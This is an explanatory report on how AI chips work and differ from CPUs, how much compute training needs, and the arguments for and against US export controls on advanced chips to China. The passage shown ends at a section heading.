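# AI chips, the democracies that make them, and the case for and against chip export controls

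## AI chips, computing power and export controls: the background

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind chatbots, image generators and almost all other current AI. They do that arithmetic far faster and more cheaply than an ordinary computer's main processor, and AI companies install them in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Only a few firms can design these chips, make them or build the machines used to make them, and most are based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration to limit the chips that China can buy. Governments, chip companies and researchers disagree about whether it should.

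### Transistors, chips and nodes

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Its two states, on and off, stand for 1 and 0, and circuits of transistors calculate with numbers written in those digits. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of these circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A semiconductor conducts electricity better than rubber and worse than copper, and engineers can precisely control how well it conducts. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 AI chip to which others are often compared, has 80 billion transistors.

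Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy, and more of them fit on a chip. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number per chip roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. The industry calls each manufacturing generation a node and names it in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means denser and more efficient transistors.

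The number in a node name, such as "5 nm", does not measure any part of the chip. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the Intel veteran Paolo Gargini says that node names had stopped matching physical dimensions by 2011. Intel's "22 nm" transistors of that year had gates (the part that turns the current on and off) 26 nm long. At the 5 nm node, neighbouring gates sit about 50 nm apart. Policy papers often miss this. For example, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), an early case for export controls, says that each transistor in a leading chip measures 5 nm. The error barely affects the paper's argument, because a smaller node number still indicates a more advanced factory.

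### Three kinds of processor, and the term "AI chip"

The central processing unit (CPU) is the processor that runs ordinary programs. It does calculations largely one after another and can handle almost any task, including simple AI tasks.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out many calculations at once. Nvidia, founded in 1993, developed its GPUs to draw the images in video games. Neural networks need similar arithmetic. In 2012, two graduate students at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network that ran on GPUs. Nvidia and its rivals now sell GPUs made mainly for AI work in data centres, and these are the most common AI chips.

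An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of task, which makes it less flexible but usually faster and more energy-efficient. The best-known ASIC for AI is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which the company first used internally in 2015, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress.

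Definitions of "AI chip" vary. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used the term for GPUs, some ASICs and field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure), but not for CPUs. Three years later Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told the Associated Press that "there really isn't a completely agreed-upon definition", in an article that Euronews published as *Nvidia's AI chips are the secret behind tools like ChatGPT* (2023). In this report, an AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations of neural networks, such as a data-centre GPU or a TPU. "AI accelerator" means the same thing, although some engineers use that term only for the finished device that contains the chip.

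The vagueness of the term "AI chip" causes more problems for statistics than for law. US rules set numerical limits on what a chip can do, so regulators don't have to decide whether it counts as an AI chip. Market figures, however, depend on the definition. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* left TPUs out of its estimate of Nvidia's market share because Google rented them out rather than selling them. Excluding them makes Nvidia's share look larger.

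### Training, inference and computing power

In training, a program shows a model examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its outputs. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A long training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

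A chip shortage can therefore hold back a developer both in building a model and in serving it to users. It can also affect the quality of the model's answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, science and programming when a model uses more computation on intermediate steps before it answers.

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment that involves floating-point numbers. Such a number consists of a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base, as 3.14 is 314 × 10⁻². Multiplying two of them is one FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second, and describes the speed of a chip. The two are easy to confuse, and a simple formula connects them:

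total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer who runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) performs roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. With half the chips, the same training run would take 60 days. A developer who cannot get more chips has to wait longer, train a smaller model or find a method that needs less arithmetic.

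"Computing power", or "compute", means the amount of calculation available or used. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits (binary digits) in each number doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI. A figure in FLOP/s therefore means little without the bit length. To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power.

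### How an AI chip is made

Production begins with design. Engineers decide what the chip should do, then use electronic design automation software to turn the plan into a physical layout of the circuits. They design for a particular node at a particular factory, and a leading AI chip takes them a year or longer. Most design firms own no factory, so they send their files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

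Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab and starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch away the material that the developed coating leaves bare, deposit new layers and inspect the result. The fab repeats this cycle, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries many complete chips. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which needs a near-vacuum because air absorbs the light. Separate companies build these machines, known together as chipmaking equipment, so a government can restrict the equipment, the chips or both.

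Memory comes from other manufacturers. An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so with ordinary memory it would spend much of its time idle. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ease this problem by stacking memory chips so that a large store of data fits right beside the processor.

In packaging, workers and machines cut the wafer into rectangles called dies, test them and enclose each good one in a protective casing. Advanced packaging also joins a processor die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one working unit, often on a shared base that carries signals between them.

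In the last stage, assembly, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build them into servers with CPUs, storage and network connections. The servers go into racks in a data centre. An AI chip is of little use without the rest of the server, so vendors often sell whole servers or racks.

Policy analysts call a stage of the chip supply chain a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* uses the term for equipment, materials, design software and licensed designs that China's chip industry needed and could get only from the United States and its allies.

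### Export controls and licences

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The government may grant the licence, so a control is not necessarily a ban. In the United States the main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the destination. The law also applies outside the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. It covers controlled items that foreign companies re-export, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of US content.

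An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the exporter gives it a strong reason not to, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The H200 still needed a licence, but Chinese companies now had a realistic chance of buying it.

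With remote access, a developer can also use a chip that never crosses a border, by renting time on it over a network in someone else's data centre. Chinese AI companies turned to remote access after Washington tightened its chip rules in 2023, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to restrict it.

### The argument for restriction and its main rival

The case for using export controls in this way rests on four claims:

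1. Advanced AI needs AI chips in large quantities.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips.
3. Those firms sit in democratic states.
4. Those states should therefore restrict sales to rivals, above all China.

In 2020, CSET's Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published an early form of the argument for chip export controls. General-purpose AI software, data and algorithms were hard for governments to control, they wrote, which left the hardware. Using older or general-purpose chips would make leading AI work many times more expensive, and the supply chains for the best chips ran through the United States and a few allied democracies. A shorter CSET brief that year forecast that if these countries acted together to limit China's access to chipmaking technology, they could keep it from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade.

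Khan and Flynn proposed a narrower policy than the fourth claim suggests. They wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China the more advanced chipmaking equipment. But they wanted the democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, and to refuse only its military and surveillance agencies. They reasoned that if China could buy good chips, it would have less reason to make its own, and its dependence would give the democracies leverage over weapons programmes and human rights. The US controls of October 2022 went further and restricted advanced chips as well as equipment. Evidence about one policy therefore does not settle the merits of the other. If a ban on chips speeds up Chinese production, for example, that counts against the ban but may strengthen the case for withholding the equipment.

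The "therefore" in the fourth claim also depends on further assumptions. The first three claims describe an industry, and all three could be true even if restriction failed. Restriction works only if the supplying countries maintain it together and China cannot make up the loss by smuggling chips, renting them or building its own. Even if it works, the security gained has to be worth more than the lost sales.

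Opponents of broad controls can accept this whole description of the industry and still conclude that selling chips to China is the way to preserve the lead. On this view, revenue from China pays for the research that keeps the leading firms ahead, and Chinese customers who can buy the best chips have little reason to finance a domestic competitor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in its 2020 paper *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* that China would eventually become a chip producer whatever the United States did, and that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China. President Trump has made a similar argument about all but the most advanced chips. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said on the day of the November 2026 rule on remote access, as reported in CBS News' *After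 Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

Supporters and opponents of export controls differ most over how China responds, and there is some evidence for each side. American firms sold widely in China before 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, that trade earned them revenue and also helped China develop some competitive capabilities, so selling did not reliably keep China dependent. China already wanted self-sufficiency before the 2022 controls. In 2020, Khan and Flynn described a ten-year, $150 billion state programme for its chip industry. The controls may still have made that goal more urgent. Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) expected the latest measures to cause an acute short-term shortage for Chinese developers and to give Beijing more reason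 to build up its own industry. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was already training its next generation of models on chips it had designed in-house.

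## How an AI chip differs from a general-purpose processor

AI chips and CPUs are built from the same kind of transistor, and the same factories can make both. Their designers use the transistors differently because neural networks need unusually regular calculations.

### The calculation

Each artificial neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −1. The sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. One common function turns negative numbers into zero, so this neuron's output is 0.

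In the simplest kind of layer, all the neurons receive the same inputs. If each neuron's weights form one row of a table, or matrix, then computing the layer means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs. To process many lists together, such as one for each word of a question to a chatbot, a program sets them side by side to form a second matrix and multiplies the two matrices. Most of the arithmetic in a modern network is matrix multiplication.

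When two matrices are multiplied, each number in the result comes from one row of the first and one column of the second. None of these numbers depends on the others, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once. The steps are also identical and their order doesn't depend on the data, which makes the work far more predictable than most software.

### What the transistors do

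In an ordinary program, the next step often depends on the result of the last one. CPU designers therefore use many transistors to keep the arithmetic units from waiting. Caches hold recently used data close by. Branch predictors predict which path the program will take, so that work on it can start early. Other circuits reorder instructions to fill gaps. All of this circuitry takes up space and uses electricity, but does none of the program's arithmetic.

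*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which devoted only 2% of its area to control circuits, 30% to arithmetic and 37% to on-chip data storage. The TPU had 25 times as many multiply-and-add units as one die of the Nvidia K80, a GPU used in the same data centres. Yet it drew about 40 watts when busy, compared with 98 for the GPU die and 145 for an Intel server CPU.

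A GPU lies between a general-purpose processor and a chip built only for AI. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data, and enough control circuitry to run many other kinds of parallel program. Nvidia's newer GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100's ordinary units perform 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and its tensor cores perform about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. That is nearly 15 times as many, partly because the numbers are shorter.

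### Inside a matrix unit

At the heart of the first TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 cells. Each cell can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, after the beating of the heart, because numbers move through it in a steady rhythm:

1. The chip loads a 256 × 256 block of weights into the grid, one weight per cell, and leaves them there.
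2. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right at each tick of the chip's clock.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the sum that arrives from the cell above and sends the total to the cell below.
4. Finished sums leave at the bottom, 256 per tick, while the next block of weights loads in the background.

Each row of the grid starts one tick after the row above it, so the inputs and sums meet at the right moment. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the grid saves energy by reading each number once and using it in 256 multiplications as it crosses.

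The chip has 65,536 cells, each of which does two operations per clock tick. At 700 million ticks a second, its peak speed is about 92 trillion operations per second. The Intel CPU in the same study peaked at 2.6 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

A larger grid isn't always faster. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a 512 × 512 version and tried it on a network with a 600 × 600 matrix. The original grid covers that matrix in nine blocks and takes 18 microseconds. The larger grid needs only four blocks, but it takes 32 microseconds because each block takes four times as long and many cells do no useful work.

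### Shorter numbers

Scientific programs often use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Neural networks work with much less precise arithmetic, because a small error in one of billions of weights rarely changes the output. Developers take advantage of this by quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to a shorter format.

Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the estimates are 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between memory and processor.

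The shortest format in common use has four bits, which can represent only 16 different values. The chip stores a shared scaling factor with each small group of numbers, so a group of tiny weights and a group of large ones can use the same 16 patterns. Google doubled the speed of the matrix unit in its current training chip, the TPU 8t, by adding circuits for 4-bit arithmetic (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

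The number formats used in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further, so this source of progress is running out.

### Memory and links between chips

The memory on the processor itself is far too small to hold a large model. The TPU 8t has 128 megabytes of on-chip memory and 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is fast mainly because thousands of short connections link it to the processor. These connections run through an interposer, a shared base under both that is usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. It carries far more data than a circuit board could.

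The interposer also helps designers get around the limit on die size. Manufacturers can't make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory in one package.

The largest models don't fit on one chip. Engineers divide each matrix among several chips, which calculate their parts and then exchange the results. Two H100s can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's NVLink, about seven times the speed of the standard server connection. That is about a quarter of the speed at which each H100 reads its own memory, so engineers try to divide the work in ways that limit how much data the chips exchange.

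How the chips are linked also matters. Google connects its TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid with wrap-around edges, which suits training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. With many recent models, though, any chip may need data from any other. In a grid of 1,024 chips, a message could need 16 hops to reach its destination. Google therefore gave the TPU 8i, a sister chip for running finished models, a layout that needs at most seven.

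### When arithmetic sets the pace, and when memory does

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices produces n² numbers. Each one requires n multiplications and about n additions, so the whole job takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which means moving at least 3n² numbers. As n grows, the arithmetic therefore increases faster than the data traffic. With 16-bit numbers, which occupy two bytes each, the chip performs

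2n³ ÷ (3n² × 2 bytes) = n/3 operations per byte.

A chip's own balance between arithmetic and memory shows whether that is enough. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity: half the weights in each small group are zero, and the chip skips them. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, as the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page points out. The memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The break-even point is therefore

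989 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion ≈ 295 operations per byte.

Memory bandwidth limits the H100's speed below 295 operations per byte, and arithmetic throughput limits it above that. Multiplying two n × n matrices reaches this ratio at n ≈ 890. For n = 8,192, a realistic size in a large model, the H100 needs at least 1.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.12 milliseconds to move the data, so its arithmetic units can stay busy almost all the time. Real programs do somewhat worse, since the chip can't hold whole matrices of this size and has to fetch some numbers more than once. Engineers call this kind of comparison roofline analysis.

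Text generation requires far less arithmetic for each byte read from memory. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in a standard model each new token requires every weight. The chip reads each two-byte weight and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte, while the H100 could do 295 in the time it takes to read that byte.

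An H100 running a model with 30 billion weights, which fill 60 gigabytes, needs 18 milliseconds per token to read the weights and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It therefore can't produce more than about 56 tokens per second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip processes many users' conversations together so that each weight it reads contributes to a token for every user. With about 295 conversations in the batch, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights from memory. Actual batches are often smaller, because the memory must also store working data for each conversation and because larger batches make each user wait longer.

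Nvidia's H200 shows how much memory matters. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and 1.4 times the memory speed. On Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, Nvidia reports up to 1.9 times as much output. That gain exceeds the increase in memory speed partly because the larger memory let the H200 run batches of 32 in the test, against 8 for the H100.

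Reading a prompt is more like the large matrix multiplication, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. Engineers call this stage prefill and the token-by-token stage decode. Chip designers now build separate products for the two. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT, for example, use the same processor die, but the 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory for decode.

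### GPUs, TPUs and other designs

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are both built around systolic arrays. The two companies design these chips mainly for their own data centres and rent them to customers, so they can match the hardware to software and workloads they know well. A GPU has to suit thousands of buyers, so it is more flexible. The two types have become more alike since Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs, and data-centre GPUs now get most of their speed from dedicated matrix circuits.

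An engineer can adapt a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) to a new algorithm without replacing the chip, by loading a file that sets the connections between its small logic blocks. But the circuits that make the chip adjustable take up space and slow it down. CSET wrote in 2020 that users mostly chose FPGAs to run trained models and usually chose GPUs to train them.

In a phone, the CPU, a GPU and often a small AI core share one chip. The AI core does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre chip but uses only a few watts, while an H100 draws up to 700. It can recognise speech, improve photographs and run small language models, but the phone's battery and comparatively slow memory rule out large ones.

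Some designers keep all the data on the chip instead of using HBM. The Groq 3, which Nvidia sells alongside its GPUs, has only about 500 megabytes of memory but reads it at roughly 80 terabytes per second, according to the data-centre blog Hashrate Index. The 60-gigabyte model from the example above would need at least 120 of these chips.

The table compares current data-centre chips with the H100 and H200. The figures for Nvidia's Rubin come from Nvidia, those for the TPUs from Gupta and Mugazambi, and most of those for the B300 and the Ascends from Epoch AI. Speeds are in PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second) for the shortest number format each chip supports. Nvidia's speeds exclude sparsity. Because the formats differ, the next column multiplies speed by bit length and divides by the H100's result. US export rules use the same product, called total processing performance (TPP). The last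 column uses the previous section's calculation to show how many conversations a chip would have to serve at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limited its speed.

| Chip | Peak speed (PFLOP/s) | Speed × bits (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Break-even batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera (server CPU, 88 cores) | not listed | – | up to 1,500 | 1.2 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 (8-bit) | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 |
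| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 (8-bit) | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 13.5 (4-bit) | 3.4 | 288 | 8 | 422 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 (4-bit) | 8.8 | 288 | 19.2 | 456 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 3.2 | 216 | 6.5 | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 10.1 (4-bit) | 2.6 | 288 | 8.6 | 294 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (prefill) | 2 (4-bit) | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 313 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (decode) | 2 (4-bit) | 0.5 | 144 | 4 | 125 |

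Published chip specifications can depend on favorable assumptions, and they can change after a chip is announced. Nvidia advertises a speed of 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin, which again assumes sparsity. Tom's Hardware reported a memory speed of 22 terabytes per second when Nvidia launched the chip, but Nvidia now lists 19.2. Huawei's 950PR also reached customers with less memory than announced. TrendForce reports that in the Atlas 350 card it has 112 gigabytes at 1.4 terabytes per second.

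From the H100 to Rubin, arithmetic speed grew almost ninefold and memory speed less than sixfold, so Rubin needs larger batches to stay busy. Memory speed has long grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years and memory speed only every 4.1 years, a gap engineers call the memory wall. FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of how well a chip serves chatbots. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that also counts memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

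### How large is the advantage over a CPU?

Google began work on the TPU because its engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to meet the demand with CPUs. The TPU went from design to deployment in 15 months.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with the Intel CPU and the Nvidia K80 GPU by running six of Google's neural networks, which represented 95% of the inference work in its data centres. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Per watt, the TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work as the CPU server. Excluding the power used by the CPUs that every TPU server needs, the advantage was 41 to 83 times.

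The speedups varied widely around these averages. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one network but only 1.2 times as fast on another. The first network performed 1,750 operations for each byte of weights it read, and the second performed 96. Below about 1,350, the TPU's speed was limited by how fast it could read weights from memory. Its memory was slower than the GPU's, so most of its 65,536 cells sat idle on networks like the second. The researchers estimated that the GPU's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

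The TPU's lead over the CPU and GPU depended partly on a response-time limit. Google's developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. On one network, the CPU and GPU could process only 16 requests at a time within that limit, while the TPU could process 200. Without the limit, the CPU and GPU would have handled more than twice as many requests per second as they did with it.

The study is Google's assessment of its own chip, and the K80 was not the newest GPU of its day. Google excluded Nvidia's later Maxwell design because it lacked the error protection Google required in its servers. The results are still valuable because the researchers measured real workloads and published unfavorable cases as well as favorable ones.

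CSET's 2020 estimates, which advocates of export controls have relied on, cover a still wider range. CSET estimated that chips from the newest nodes were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips from old ones, counting production and electricity over a three-year working life. It also estimated that chips specialised for AI were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as CPUs for training. Multiplying the two gives a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. CSET equated a thousandfold gain with 26 years of improvement in CPUs, which implies that CPU efficiency doubles every 2.6 years.

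The estimate for newer nodes comes from a model in which CSET calculated what a GPU with the same area as Nvidia's P100, a 2016 chip, would cost at different nodes. At 5 nm it would have 90.7 billion transistors instead of 15 billion and cost $238 to buy from the foundry, according to eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report*. The advantage depends on the age of the rival chip and the price of electricity, since electricity is the largest cost of using an old chip.

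The range for specialised design is wide because, as Google's measurements show, an AI chip's advantage over a CPU changes with the network, the batch size, the deadline and the number format. It also depends on which CPU is the baseline and how well engineers have tuned the software on each side, so no single figure holds across all these conditions.

The upper end of CSET's range is misleading for the debate on export controls because it compares a new AI chip with an old CPU. A developer who can't buy Nvidia's best product would realistically use an older or weaker AI chip, and the disadvantage would be far smaller than a thousandfold. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 6.75 times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. If the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000, the gap is about 3.4 times per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar. The Huawei price is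 an assumption, and Epoch AI expects a wider gap in practice because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

The average computing power bought per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales, prices and peak speeds of 24 chips and gives a likely range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years.

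By the same data, Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100, and Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much. The comparison favors Amazon and Google because Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturers, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin.

Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. Its example fits the slower rate better, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32% a year.

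All these trends use peak speeds from specification sheets. Cost per token is closer to what users pay for but harder to compare. Nvidia cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a B200 ran one of OpenAI's open models for about $0.02 per million tokens and an H100 ran it for $0.09. The B200 used Nvidia's own optimised software, while the H100 used a different program, and the B200 delivered tokens to each user somewhat more slowly. The B200 is surely cheaper to run, but some of the 4.5-fold difference may come from the software and the slower delivery.

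### What specialisation gives up

High-precision arithmetic is the clearest thing AI chips give up. Simulations in physics and engineering often need 64-bit numbers, because small errors build up over millions of steps. The H100's tensor cores perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Nvidia lists Rubin, two generations later, at 33 trillion, though Rubin performs a thousand times as many 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia has used the chip space for the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers pay for.

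Specialised chips also depend on CPUs. The first TPU had about a dozen instructions and received them from a CPU in the same server. On one of Google's six networks, communicating with that CPU took 76% as long as the TPU's own running time. The problem persists at a larger scale, and Google now pairs its TPUs with CPUs it designed itself so that slow data preparation doesn't delay the TPUs.

A chip like the first TPU also wastes power when it has little work, so it is worthwhile only if its owner can keep it busy. At 10% of its full workload, the first TPU still used 88% of its full power, while the Intel CPU used 56% of its own. Jouppi and colleagues attribute this to the short design schedule, which left no time for energy-saving features.

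The biggest risk with a specialised chip is that algorithms change after its design is fixed. At a leading computer architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on chips for neural networks concentrated on convolutional networks, the type then best known for recognising images, which made up only about 5% of Google's workload. Almost all large language models now use the transformer, a different design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. GPUs could run transformers at once because programmers only had to write new software, whereas a chip with another kind of network fixed in its circuits could not have run them.

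### Software and CUDA

A new chip is of little use until programmers can run their models on it. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. It includes extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that translates the code into GPU instructions, and libraries of routines for common tasks such as matrix multiplication. The programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it at once, each on different data.

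Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, years before neural networks became its main market. The Toronto students who won the 2012 ImageNet contest used CUDA to write their program. Few AI researchers write kernels today. Most describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, and PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries when it runs on an Nvidia chip.

The same multiplication can run well or badly on the same chip, depending on the library. A good kernel divides the matrices into blocks that fit in the on-chip memory, fetches the next block while the current one is in use, and combines several steps to avoid writing intermediate results to the HBM and reading them back. Engineers have to redo this tuning for each new chip. Nvidia and its customers have been doing it for almost two decades, which gives the company a commercial advantage apart from its hardware.

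A rival therefore must provide its own versions of these tools. Google's compiler, XLA, translates models into instructions for TPUs, and the company is testing a version of PyTorch that runs on them directly. Epoch AI judges Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, to be far less mature, so Huawei's chips probably achieve a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's do. Huawei has responded with CANN Next, which imitates CUDA to make switching easier. Wccftech, a hardware news site, says CANN Next is one reason Huawei's Ascend 950PR appeals to Chinese buyers more than earlier models did, and reports that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the chip.

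## Why advanced AI depends on large numbers of AI chips

An H100 does the arithmetic of a neural network roughly 200 times as fast as a good server CPU. Even so, training a leading model takes so much computation that a company needs tens of thousands of these chips for months.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run depends mainly on how many parameters (weights) the model has and how many tokens of text it learns from.

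training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model reads a token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights are counted.

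For a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In a large cluster it may achieve 40% of that, because chips wait for memory and for each other. At that rate, 20,000 H100s perform 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about 70 days.

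The table shows the same calculation for two older Nvidia chips and for an illustrative CPU with 64 cores, which each do 32 operations per clock tick at 2.5 billion ticks per second. The calculations use 40% of peak speed for every chip and include only the power used by the chips themselves, with an assumed 300 watts for the CPU.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Time with 20,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 70 days | Electricity (GWh) |
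|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 70 days | 20,000 | 24 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 220 days | 63,000 | 43 |
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 21 | 9 years | 930,000 | 470 |
| 64-core server CPU | 5 | 37 years | 3.9 million | 2,000 |

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2.4 million with H100s and about $200 million with CPUs. Epoch AI puts the launch price of a P100 at $5,700 and an H100 at $34,000, so the P100s would cost $5.3 billion to buy and the H100s $680 million. In practice, the CPUs and P100s would do even worse than the table shows, because nobody could make millions of processors exchange data fast enough to keep them busy. Some recent Intel server CPUs contain small matrix units, which narrows the gap.

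The A100 is the more realistic substitute for a developer who can't buy the latest chip. It requires about three times as many chips and less than twice the electricity, which is expensive but feasible. Developers do in fact keep using older chips for a while. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their time.)

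### Why more computing power has produced better models

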